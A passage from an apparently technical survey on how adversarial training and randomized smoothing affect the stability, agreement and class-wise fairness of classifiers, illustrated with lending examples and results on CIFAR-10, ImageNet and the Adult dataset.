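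The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so Xiao and colleagues proved a separate bound for non-convex losses, with step sizes that shrink over time. This bound also contains a term proportional to εT that doesn't disappear with more data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the experiments didn't compare networks trained on neighbouring datasets.

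Uniform stability considers the worst possible pair of training sets, which may be nothing like a bank's data. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, instead average over training sets drawn from one population. Their bound depends on how much the gradient varies between examples and on how good the model is before training starts. For a convex loss, a constant step size and one pass through the data, it has the form

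ηαLT + (terms that depend on the data and the starting point) / n.

Considering typical data instead of the worst case doesn't remove the radius term from this kind of proof. A good starting point or less varied data reduces only the part that more data would also reduce. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on four image collections, the gap between robust performance on training and test data was already large at a radius of 2/255 and grew as the radius increased to 8/255. Part of that growth may reflect a harder task, since a network has to withstand stronger attacks at a larger radius.

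### Early stopping and weight averaging

In these bounds, instability builds up with every step, which gives a theoretical reason for early stopping. Too few steps leave the model poorly trained, and too many let the extra term dominate. Xiao and colleagues combined the two effects for a convex loss and found that the best number of steps for their combined bound is

T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With the constants above, adversarial training should stop about 40 times earlier than ordinary training. Real networks don't follow this ratio exactly, but it illustrates why stopping early could matter much more for adversarial training.

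Weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with their average over the course of training, is another remedy. In the bound, the distance between two models grows steadily during training, so models averaged over the whole run are about half as far apart as the final ones. This halves the limit on the generalization gap, but one term in that limit still doesn't shrink with more data.

A later method removes that term under certain conditions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, keep two copies of the weights, a working copy and a reference copy. They train the working copy on the adversarial loss plus a penalty,

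(p/2) · ‖working weights − reference weights‖²,

and after each round they move the reference copy part of the way towards the working copy. For a convex loss, the penalty gives each round a single best solution, and replacing one of n training examples can move this solution by at most 2L/(np). Since this limit doesn't depend on ε, more data makes the whole process more stable.

The proof also covers some nonconvex losses, but only if their downward curvature is limited and the penalty is strong enough to offset it. Each round must also come close to its best solution. Xiao and Zhang's group acknowledge a gap between these assumptions and real deep networks.

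They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with and without extra images labelled by a model. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training loss and data | Standard updates | Two-copy method |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| PGD, extra images | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES, extra images | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The method helped TRADES more than PGD, but extra images helped both much more than the method did. Weight averaging achieves similar robust accuracy in practice, although Xiao and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee of uniform stability. These results are only suggestive for a bank, because the experiments measured accuracy under attack, not whether retrained networks gave the same person the same prediction.

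### Measuring variance directly

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, did compare networks trained on different data. They split the training images into two halves with no image in common, trained a network on each half and compared the networks' outputs on the same test images. For one image x, an estimate of the variance from two networks is

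½ · ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖²,

where f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the networks' lists of class probabilities. Bias is the average squared distance between the correct answer and the average output over many training sets. Together, bias and variance make up the expected squared error.

Yu and colleagues used three image collections: CIFAR-10 at radii up to 20/255, and CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet at radii up to 16/255. On all three, bias rose steadily with the radius and accounted for most of the error. Variance rose to a peak near the smallest radius at which the network misclassified more than 2% of its own training images under attack, then fell. Yu and colleagues call this radius the robust interpolation threshold. They found the same pattern with ℓ₂ attacks and with a different way of dividing the error.

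A possible explanation is that, below the threshold, a network can fit every attacked training image, but this gets harder as the radius grows. The trained network then depends more on which images it has to fit. Above the threshold, the network can no longer fit them all, and adversarial training increasingly acts as a constraint that pushes networks trained on different sets towards the same imperfect predictions. This would explain why variance falls while bias continues to rise.

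For large networks, variance probably still rises with the radius at 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10. When Yu and colleagues varied the width of their network at that radius, the threshold was a width factor of 4, and wider networks could fit their attacked training images. Their main CIFAR-10 experiment used a width factor of 10, so the threshold radius for that network was probably above 8/255.

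Stopping training after 100 passes instead of 200 reduced variance and raised bias slightly. Variance still rose and then fell as the radius grew, but it peaked at a smaller radius. Starting from a network already adversarially trained on other data mainly reduced bias, whereas adding unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance. A lender often has many records without known outcomes, such as those of applicants it refused, but these applicants may differ from those who received loans.

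### Noise, dimensions and damaged images

Yu and colleagues also tested noise training without the vote at prediction time. When they added fresh noise to each batch, variance again rose and then fell as the noise level increased, but it only rose when they added noise to the images once and reused the same noisy copies. The rise and fall therefore doesn't require an attacker that adapts to the network, but it seems to require perturbations that change during training.

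The number of features also mattered. In an artificial problem with two features and 20 training points, variance rose at every step as the radius increased, because the boundary had to bend around the region of allowed changes near each point, and the bends differed greatly between samples. With 20 features and 200 points, variance rose and then fell, as it did for images. This pattern appeared with ten or more features but not with five or fewer. Loan records can have a few features or, once a bank has encoded the categories, more than a hundred, so neither result clearly applies to them.

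Yu and colleagues also found the rise and fall in adversarially trained logistic regressions with 100 features and 100 or 150 training examples. A large lender would have far more examples per feature, so its model might be unable to fit all the training data even without an attack.

On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other common damage, however, networks robustly trained at small radii had lower bias and lower variance than ordinary networks. If the same were true of records, training at a small radius might make decisions about people whose files contain errors less dependent on the training sample. The experiment doesn't establish this, because damage to an image changes many pixels at once, unlike a mistyped income.

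### Variance and changed decisions

In these results, variance can fall at large radii, which seems to conflict with Black and Fredrikson's finding that adversarial training usually increased LUF. Part of the explanation is that variance measures changes in probabilities, not decisions. If two models give an applicant a 95% and a 65% probability of approval, the variance estimate is 0.09, but both approve her. If they give 60% and 40%, the estimate is 0.04, but one approves her and the other refuses her.

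For models that are always fully confident, average variance equals disagreement, because the estimate is 1 when two models predict different classes and 0 when they predict the same one. The two measures diverge as confidence falls. If training at a larger radius moved two models' predictions from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, variance would drop from 0.64 to 0.04, but the models would still make opposite decisions. Part of the fall in variance beyond the peak may therefore come from lower confidence rather than more consistent decisions.

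The average rate of changed decisions can also fall while the number of people affected rises. Suppose that with ordinary training, each of 100 retrainings changes the decisions for the same 5% of applicants. With adversarial training, each retraining changes the decisions for a random 1%, drawn independently each time. The average rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the share of applicants whose decision changes at least once rises from 5% to 63%. Black and Fredrikson reported the share whose decision changed at least once, while Yu and colleagues reported an average.

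The studies also changed the training data by different amounts. Yu and colleagues compared networks that had no training images in common, whereas Black and Fredrikson removed one example at a time. Adversarial training might make a network less sensitive to redrawing the whole sample but more sensitive to small changes, including a change of seed.

The two studies' models may have lain on different sides of the variance peak, which could explain some of the differences between datasets but not the result for Adult. The ordinary network trained on Adult misclassified about 12% of its own training records without any attack. By Yu and colleagues' 2% criterion, it had already passed the threshold at a radius of zero, so variance should have fallen from the start. Instead, PGD more than doubled LUF. Either the different measures account for the conflict or the pattern found in images doesn't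 hold for records like these.

### Testing a range of radii on loan records

A direct test would train small networks on loan records at several radii and count the decisions that change. The radii could range from zero, through values that cover ordinary clerical errors, to the full standard deviation that Black and Fredrikson used on German Credit. The network, batch size and number of weight updates should stay the same at every radius, since each could affect stability by itself.

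At each radius, researchers could divide a large set of past customers into 20 separate samples and train a network on each sample with five different seeds. Comparing networks trained on the same sample with different seeds would show the effect of the seed, and comparing networks with the same seed across samples would show the effect of the data. Researchers could estimate LUF from another 100 networks, each trained without one record. Testing eight radii, including zero, with both PGD and TRADES would take 3,000 training runs, which is manageable for networks of this size.

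For each group, the researchers should report the variance of the probabilities, the rate of disagreement and the share of people whose decision changes at least once. They should also report errors on the training data under attack, to locate the threshold. In their chemistry study, Prastalo and Jablonka counted disagreements between networks trained on different samples, but only for networks without adversarial training.

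If disagreement rises and then falls with the radius, a bank could avoid the radii near the peak, though a larger radius might reduce accuracy too much. If variance falls but disagreement doesn't, the apparent gain comes only from less confident predictions. If LUF rises even at radii that match ordinary clerical errors, adversarial training would be a poor way to make decisions less dependent on other customers' records. Repeating the runs with early stopping and weight averaging would show whether methods that reduce robust overfitting also keep decisions from changing.

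## Do separately trained robust models agree?

If adversarial training led every network to much the same solution, retraining with a different random seed would rarely change a bank's decision. Haydn Jones and three co-authors proposed something close to this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), concluding that robust networks tend towards a universal set of internal representations. They compared networks with different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) and found that they became more alike as they became more robust. Later experiments support much of that finding, but also show that networks with similar representations can still give different answers.

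### Measuring what two networks have in common

A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers that reaches its final layer, which turns them into class scores. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons and arrange them in different orders. Jones and his co-authors therefore used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). They passed the same images through both networks and recorded the representations in two tables, A and B, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, they computed

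CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each network had only one neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons.

Correlated features can make two networks look more alike than they are. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, imagines one network with a neuron that detects cats' ears and another with a neuron that detects their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two neurons might have a correlation of 0.9 and a CKA of 0.81. The same could happen with lending models. If one relied on income and another on rent, they would score most applicants similarly, because people who earn more usually pay more rent. But they would disagree about a high earner who pays little rent because she lives with her parents.

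Jones and his co-authors used image inversion to separate such features. The method starts with a seed image, such as a toucan, and alters it by gradient descent until the network's representation of it matches that of a target image from a different class, such as a cat. If the network uses only tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and a second network that uses ears will not respond to this image as it would to a cat.

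CKA similarity between nine architectures averaged 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and was much lower on inverted images. But making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other network was. Based on this, Jones proposes a modified universality hypothesis, which holds that different architectures learn similar features under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness.

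Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a similar method at the same time and applied it to pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights, which is closer to what happens when a bank retrains a model. They trained one pair of CIFAR-10 networks in the ordinary way and another pair adversarially. For each pair, they started from random noise and built new versions of the training images that one network represented almost exactly as it did the originals. They then used CKA to measure how similarly the other network represented the originals and the rebuilt images. The table gives two figures where the result depended on which network was used to rebuild the images.

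| Measure | Ordinary pair | Adversarially trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between the two networks, original images | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| CKA between original and rebuilt images, in the other network | 0.61 and 0.56 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| Rebuilt images that both networks put in the same class | 52% and 35% | 89% and 90% |

The two robust networks mostly ignored the same differences between images. But when Nanda and colleagues searched for rebuilt images that the other network would represent as differently as possible from the originals, the CKA between the two sets fell below 0.1 for both pairs. So even robust networks that differ only in their starting weights can represent some inputs very differently. On the original images, the robust pair's representations were slightly less similar than the ordinary pair's.

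### Agreement on ordinary images

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested whether robust networks also make the same predictions. They used ImageNet1k, which has 1,000 classes, ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, and CIFAR-10. The ℓ₂ radii were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where they stopped at 1 because the images are smaller. They used seven architectures on ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet100, though two of the ImageNet1k architectures were missing at some intermediate radii. They compared pairs of networks with the same training data and radius.

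On ordinary images, average agreement between the networks fell as the radius grew, and their full lists of class probabilities did not converge. But on inverted images, which are rebuilt from the features that a particular network uses, agreement rose with the radius on both ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10, although clear differences remained. The fall in agreement is more relevant to an applicant, because she submits an ordinary record, not a reconstructed one.

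Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the networks disagreed because their representations differed. CKA has known weaknesses, such as letting a few data points dominate the score, so they added three other measures:

- Procrustes similarity rotates one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.
- Jaccard similarity finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different neighbours in the two lists together. If the lists share five, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
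- Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of representations.

On ImageNet1k, representations became more alike on all four measures as the radius grew, as Jones and his co-authors had found. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with the radius when the inputs were ordinary images. Whether representations converge therefore depends partly on the data, so it is risky to assume the same result for loan records.

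Differences in representation did not explain the disagreement on ImageNet1k. At radius 3, two networks' representations were more similar for images they classified differently than for images they classified alike, as measured by CKA, Procrustes similarity and topology divergence. Jaccard similarity was lower for the images they classified differently, but the typical difference amounted to less than one neighbour.

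### The final layer

Two networks can represent a person identically and still make different decisions about them. Suppose two of the bank's networks both reduce an applicant's record to the numbers 2 and 1. In its final layer, one network subtracts 1.8 times the second number from the first, which gives a score of 0.2, and approves her. The other subtracts 2.2 times the second number, which gives −0.2, and rejects her.

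Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the final layers differ because of the order in which a network's layers settle during training. Earlier research found that the layers closest to the input settle first and the final layer last. The representations that reach the final layers of two networks may therefore become similar only late in training, leaving little time for those layers to reach similar solutions.

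To test this, they replaced the final layer of each ImageNet1k network with radius 3 and trained only the new layer, using the standard training images for 30 passes. The resulting networks agreed with each other more than either the original robust networks or ordinary networks did. The exception was pairs that included a ResNet-18, the smallest network, whose new final layer performed poorly. The paper plots the agreement rates but does not state the size of the gain.

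The retrained networks were less accurate than the originals and lost some of their robustness. Their new final layers were trained on ordinary images, so part of the gain in agreement may come from dropping the adversarial examples rather than from the extra training. The ordinary networks used for comparison kept their original final layers. Retraining those layers might have raised their agreement too, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain requires robust representations.

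A bank could take a related approach, keeping the earlier layers fixed and refitting only the final one when new customers arrive. This would keep the representations the same between updates, but it would not help when the bank replaces the whole network.

### Whether lower accuracy explains the disagreement

Larger radii usually reduce clean accuracy, and less accurate models have more room to disagree. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ that add up to no more than 100%, then

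|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ e₁ + e₂.

The upper limit is the one explained earlier. The two models reach the lower limit when the more accurate one makes mistakes only on inputs the other also gets wrong, and both give the same wrong answer on those inputs.

Two binary classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10% of people. If each is 80% accurate, the range is 0 to 40%. If their errors are statistically independent, they disagree on 9.5% of people in the first case and 32% in the second. Lower accuracy allows more disagreement but doesn't guarantee it, because two inaccurate models can make exactly the same mistakes.

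Klabunde and colleagues published ImageNet1k accuracies that average 75.6% for ordinary networks and 63.0% for robust networks at radius 3. With those accuracies, the average pair of ordinary networks could disagree on 3% to 49% of images, and the average pair of robust networks on 7% to 74%. The paper reports that actual agreement was not close to either limit. The robust networks could have agreed much more than they did, so the fall in agreement was not an inevitable result of their lower accuracy.

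Relative to the possible range, however, agreement rose with robustness. Disagreement can become more frequent while falling as a share of its maximum. Suppose two binary classifiers with 95% accuracy disagree on 6% of people, and two with 80% accuracy disagree on 18%. The rate triples, but it falls from 60% of the maximum to 45%. Klabunde and colleagues give this relative measure little weight because networks are unlikely to reach maximum disagreement, which requires them to share as few correct answers as possible and never make the same mistake. Independent errors are a more plausible comparison, but they lead to the same conclusion in this example, with disagreement falling from 63% of the expected rate to 56%. So robust networks may share more of their errors and still disagree more often because they make more errors. The shared errors would matter to a researcher studying what the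 networks have learned, but the applicant's decision would still be three times as likely to differ between two models.

On CIFAR-10, some pairs of models had to disagree because their accuracies differed so much. At radius 1, the ResNet-18 was 86.1% accurate and a larger network, ResNeXt-50, was 57.5% accurate, so they had to disagree on at least 28.7% of images. With ordinary training, the minimum for these two was 11.8%. Larger networks should not normally do so much worse than smaller ones, so better training might have removed some of this disagreement.

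### Disagreement between ordinary networks

Ordinary networks that differ only by chance in training provide a baseline. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five image collections, varying the starting weights, the order of the data and the random changes made to training images. The last column of the table gives twice the average error rate, the most that two networks of that accuracy could disagree. iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

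| Dataset | Accuracy | Disagreement | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 53.5% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 78.1% |

Accuracy doesn't determine how often separately trained networks disagree. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks had similar accuracy, but the CIFAR-100 networks disagreed almost twice as often. The iNaturalist networks were 12 points less accurate than the CIFAR-100 networks but disagreed at nearly the same rate.

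Most disagreement involves errors, though. On CIFAR-10, networks disagreed on 54% of misclassified images but only 2.6% of correctly classified ones. A training method that causes more errors is therefore likely to increase disagreement unless it also makes the errors more consistent.

This baseline can't be compared directly with the robust networks in Klabunde and colleagues' study, because those networks also differ in architecture. At radius 3 on ImageNet1k, the ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 53.1% and the largest network, Wide ResNet-50-4, has an accuracy of 69.7%, so they must disagree on at least 16.6% of images. That is more than the 15.2% for ordinary ImageNet networks that differ only through chance. A bank that retrains the same architecture with a new seed would avoid the disagreement caused by differences in architecture. To isolate the effect of adversarial training on decisions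 about people, researchers would need to compare robust networks that differ only in seed with ordinary networks that differ only in seed, as in the test on loan records outlined in the previous section.

### Replacing one robust model with another

When a model is updated, the new version may get wrong some cases that the old one got right. These errors are called negative flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reports how many occur between seven robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, which differ in architecture and training method. It also reports robustness negative flips, which are images that the old network classified correctly under attack and the new one does not. The researchers attacked each network separately, so the altered image that fools the new network may differ from those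 that failed to fool the old one.

One update barely changed the error rate on unaltered images, from 12.97% to 12.89%. But on 4.09% of all images, the new network was wrong where the old one had been right, so it must also have corrected the old one's errors on 4.17%. The predicted class therefore changed for at least 8.3% of images, and for as many as 17.1% if the networks gave different wrong answers whenever both were wrong.

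Robustness was no more consistent. Even when the new network was more robust overall, between about 2% and 6% of images lost their protection against small alterations. Most of these images were still classified correctly when unaltered, so checking only predictions on unaltered images would miss most of the losses. If the bank had told an applicant that no small error in her record could change a correct decision, that might not be true of its next model.

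Angioni and colleagues proposed a training method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), to reduce both kinds of flip. It starts from the new network and trains it further on attacked images with the loss

γ · L + α · D(f, new) + β · [old network correct] · D(f, old).

Here L is the ordinary loss on the attacked image, f is the network in training, and D is half the squared distance between two networks' class scores. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The term in brackets equals 1 if the old network classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the method preserves the old network's correct answers without copying its mistakes.

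They compared RCAT with simple replacement and two other methods on ten updates. Of the updates that improved both clean and robust accuracy, these ten had the most robustness negative flips. One of the other methods, positive-congruent training (PCT), draws the new network towards the old one on unaltered images, and the other, PCAT, does the same on attacked images. The table shows averages over the ten updates.

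| Method | Error, unaltered images | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replacement | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| PCT | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| PCAT | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

PCT reduced ordinary negative flips the most but more than tripled the number of images that lost their protection. RCAT removed about a third of ordinary negative flips and kept robustness nearly unchanged. Overall, it reduced robustness negative flips by only 0.18 percentage points, or about four of the 2,000 images tested under attack. In three of the ten updates, it increased them.

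These experiments did not include matching updates between ordinary networks, so they can't show whether robust training causes more flips. They do show that robustness alone doesn't preserve correct decisions from one model to the next, and some flips remained even with a penalty designed to prevent them. The penalty also makes the new model depend on the old one, so if chance shaped the old model's decisions, some of that influence would persist. Ensembles reduce the influence of chance by averaging over many training runs.

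### Disagreement as a defence

Disagreement between models can help an institution under attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) studies sets of small decision trees with nearly the best possible performance. A decision tree classifies a record by applying a series of tests to its features. If an attacker finds records that fool the tree in use, the institution can switch to another tree that is about as accurate but makes different mistakes.

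A simple inequality explains why the trees have to disagree. On the attacked records,

|error of the new tree − error of the attacked tree| ≤ disagreement between the two trees.

Suppose an attack alters every record and makes the tree in use misclassify 60% of them. If another tree disagrees with it on only 10% of all records, that tree must be wrong on at least 50%. If they disagree on 40%, the other tree's error could be as low as 20%. Disagreement is necessary for the defence to work but not sufficient, because the trees may disagree on records that the tree in use classified correctly.

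Hsu and colleagues tested this on several datasets, including COMPAS. They altered records in every allowed way that would make the best tree err, then measured how accurately the other trees classified the altered records. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's on unaltered data were usually more accurate on the altered records. As the researchers selected larger and more diverse groups of trees, the accuracy of the group's top tree on those records rose. An institution would achieve that accuracy only if it could tell which tree to switch to.

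Diversity also reduced privacy. In a separate test, the researchers trained trees on 100 records and tried to reconstruct those records from up to 200 of the trees. They reconstructed the records more accurately from trees that differed widely than from trees similar to the best one.

None of the trees were adversarially trained. The COMPAS result concerns the robustness of an institution that can change models, whereas PGD and TRADES aim to make a single model resist attack. The two aims conflict for a defendant whose record stays the same, because rotating among trees that disagree makes an attack harder to repeat but may make the defendant's predicted risk depend on which tree the court is using at the time.

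Hsu and colleagues also proved that the set of good trees changes little when the training data change slightly. If K of n training records change, every tree whose training objective (error rate plus a penalty for size) was within a tolerance t of the best remains within t + 2K/n of the new best. With 1,000 records and ten changes, the tolerance grows by two percentage points. In their experiments, more than 80% of the trees stayed in the expanded set when 6% of the records changed. Individual decisions can still change, because the trees in the set disagree and a small change in the data can lead the institution to choose a different one.

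## Who bears the accuracy loss, and can a decision still be reversed?

Models that give the same predictions after retraining can still harm applicants if those predictions are wrong, or if a refused applicant can do little to change the outcome. Average accuracy does not show either problem. Suppose a robust training method lowers a bank's accuracy from 90% to 88%. If the whole loss falls on a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, accuracy for that group drops by 20 percentage points.

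### Uneven losses between image classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured how adversarial training affects each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Every class has the same number of images, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences. The table shows error rates for the two classes with the highest error under ordinary training and the two with the lowest. At the attack radius used, 8/255, the ordinary network misclassified every attacked image.

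| Class | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, PGD | Error under attack, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Clean accuracy on images of cats fell by more than 23 points with little gain in robustness, while clean accuracy on images of cars fell by about four points with a large gain. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with a larger network, with images of house numbers, with ℓ₂ attacks and with randomized smoothing.

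They conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes harder. That is clearly true in percentage points, but the clean error roughly tripled for both cats and cars. The error for cats was 6.3 times the error for cars under ordinary training and 5.7 times under PGD. These figures alone could mean that adversarial training multiplies the error of every class by a similar factor, which adds the most percentage points where the error was already high.

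The same paper gives a theoretical example with two classes, one tightly clustered and one spread out. Suppose a bank judges applicants on a single score. The scores of those who would default cluster around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of an equal number who would repay spread around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cutoff that minimizes ordinary errors is −0.34. At that cutoff, the bank refuses 12% of good borrowers and approves 5% of bad ones.

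If the model must also withstand changes of up to 1, an attacker can move everyone 1 closer to the other class. The best cutoff is then 0.24, because a higher cutoff refuses a few more of the spread-out good borrowers but catches many of the tightly clustered bad ones. On unaltered records, the new cutoff refuses 19% of good borrowers and approves 1% of bad ones. The average error rises from 8.5% to 10.1%, but good borrowers bear all of the increase and the bank makes fewer bad loans.

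### Reweighting and larger radii

To reduce these gaps, Xu and colleagues continued training a robust network and measured each class's error on held-out images. If a class's error exceeded the average by more than a set margin, such as five points, they gave that class more weight in the loss. They did this separately for natural error and boundary error, the two parts of robust error in TRADES. In a second version, they enlarged the attack radius to as much as 16/255 for classes with high boundary error.

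| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean error, average | Clean error, worst class | Error under attack, average | Error under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 14.6% | 31.2% | 57.7% | 84.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 19.6% | 39.1% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| Reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Reweighting and larger radii | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

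Reweighting removed about a third of the worst class's clean error and raised the average clean error by only half a point. (The paper's two tables differ by a point on the worst class's clean error under PGD.) Reweighting was less effective at reducing boundary error. Giving more weight to the boundary error of deer lowered that error but raised the clean error for deer. Larger radii avoided this problem but slightly raised the average clean error.

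On the house numbers, the combined method even lowered average clean error, from 9.4% to 7.7%. But *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that adjusting the class weights reduced overall accuracy or robustness. It attributes part of the gap to classes that are easy to confuse because they share features.

Later work has refined the remedies. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes one method that focuses on whichever class performs worst and another that sets weights and radii to trade robustness between similar classes. But *FERD* (2025) still calls large gaps between classes an inevitable result of improving overall robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) measures these gaps in a trained model without retraining or attacking it, and cites earlier evidence that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between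 classes.

### Groups of people

In lending, the classes are people who repay and people who default, so an accuracy gap between them means that the bank makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Demographic groups, such as men and women or younger and older applicants, each contain both kinds of borrower, so results about image classes such as cats and cars don't show how adversarial training affects these groups.

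*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on the Adult dataset to predict high incomes without using sex as a feature. With ordinary training, the logistic regression predicted a high income for men 19.0 percentage points more often than for women. With PGD training, the gap was 18.5 points. The neural network's gap was 18.6 points with ordinary training and 18.3 with PGD training.

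Another measure is less reassuring. Among people who really had high incomes, the models correctly identified men more often than women. The gap was 12.2 points for the ordinary logistic regression and 17.3 for the PGD version, while the network's gap rose only from 8.0 to 8.7. These figures come from three runs and vary by four to five points between runs, so the increases are uncertain. The paper also cites earlier work by Sooksatra and colleagues in which adversarial training worsened a related measure of unfairness on Adult.

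The attack used in training could change each feature by at most 0.1, less than the stated radius of 0.3, because it took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record. Larger changes during training might affect the groups differently.

Adding a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities roughly halved the gap in positive predictions. Balanced accuracy fell by about five points for the logistic regression and three for the network. Both models also went from correctly identifying high-earning men more often to correctly identifying high-earning women more often, with a difference of 8.7 points for the network. A bank that reports only one measure of group fairness could therefore miss a change in another.

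### How smoothing can erase a narrow class

Randomized smoothing can also favour some classes, because noise moves some copies of a record into neighbouring classes. A class that occupies a narrow range loses votes to the classes on both sides of it.

Suppose a bank refuses applicants with scores below −0.5, approves those above 0.5, and asks those in between for a guarantor. If the bank smooths this rule with noise of σ = 1, 37% of the noisy copies of an applicant at −0.3 fall in the middle range and 42% fall in the refusal range. The original rule would give her a loan with a guarantor, but the smoothed rule refuses her. The table shows how the middle range shrinks as the noise grows.

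| σ | Width of the middle range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 1.17 | 0 |

Certificates disappear sooner as the noise increases. Above σ = 0.74, fewer than half of an applicant's noisy copies stay in the middle range, even if the applicant is at its centre, so Cohen and colleagues' procedure can't certify anyone in that range.

With more features, much less noise is enough to stop a smoothed classifier from ever predicting a class, because each feature adds its own noise. Mohapatra and colleagues analysed a two-class problem in which one class fills a ball of radius 1. The smoothed classifier stops predicting that class at a noise level of σ = 0.65 with three features, but at only σ = 0.14 with 50.

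Approval regions in lending are rarely enclosed on all sides, since an applicant can hardly have too much income, but smoothing can cut off their corners. Suppose a bank approves anyone who exceeds a minimum for both income and savings, and an applicant exceeds each by 0.25. At σ = 0.5, each feature stays above its minimum in 69% of her noisy copies, but both do so in only 48%, so the smoothed rule refuses her even though the original rule approves her. Mohapatra and colleagues prove more generally that, with two classes, enough noise will shrink any unbounded region that lies on one side of a flat boundary, unless the region fills that whole side.

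They also measured class accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same noise level in training and in the vote.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average certified radius of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |

The last column makes more noise look better because it leaves out the people the classifier gets wrong. If each wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero, the average radius peaks at 0.51 and then declines.

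### Why noise training need not fix the problem

Noise training can widen the region assigned to a compact class and offset some of the shrinkage caused by smoothing. Without noise training, the worst class in Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments had zero accuracy even at σ = 0.12. But the widening and the shrinkage need not cancel, because noise training reduces the average loss on single noisy copies, while the final decision depends on a vote over many of them.

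In the guarantor example, the result depends on how many past customers fall in each range. Suppose customers are spread evenly along the scale and a network learns the best possible answers for noisy copies at σ = 1. Just inside the edges of the middle range, noisy copies from the two wide ranges outnumber those from the middle. Training alone therefore narrows the middle range to a width of 0.37, and the vote then shrinks it to nothing.

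Now suppose that each class has the same number of customers and that the outer ranges are each three units wide. The middle class is more densely packed, so noise training widens its range to about 2.1. The vote narrows this range only slightly, so about 17% of the customers in each outer class get the middle class's answer. Noise training makes the shrinkage worse in the first case and overcorrects for it in the second.

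Training on more noisy copies of each image didn't reliably help the worst class either. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy rose from 46% with one copy to 51% with ten, but fell to zero with 50.

These experiments concern image classes, so they don't show whether smoothing harms one group of people more than another. It could if a group's creditworthy members had records in a narrow region surrounded by refusals. Retraining might rarely reverse the refusals these people receive, because the smoothing vote would replace approvals in that region with refusals each time.

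### Recourse when small changes no longer matter

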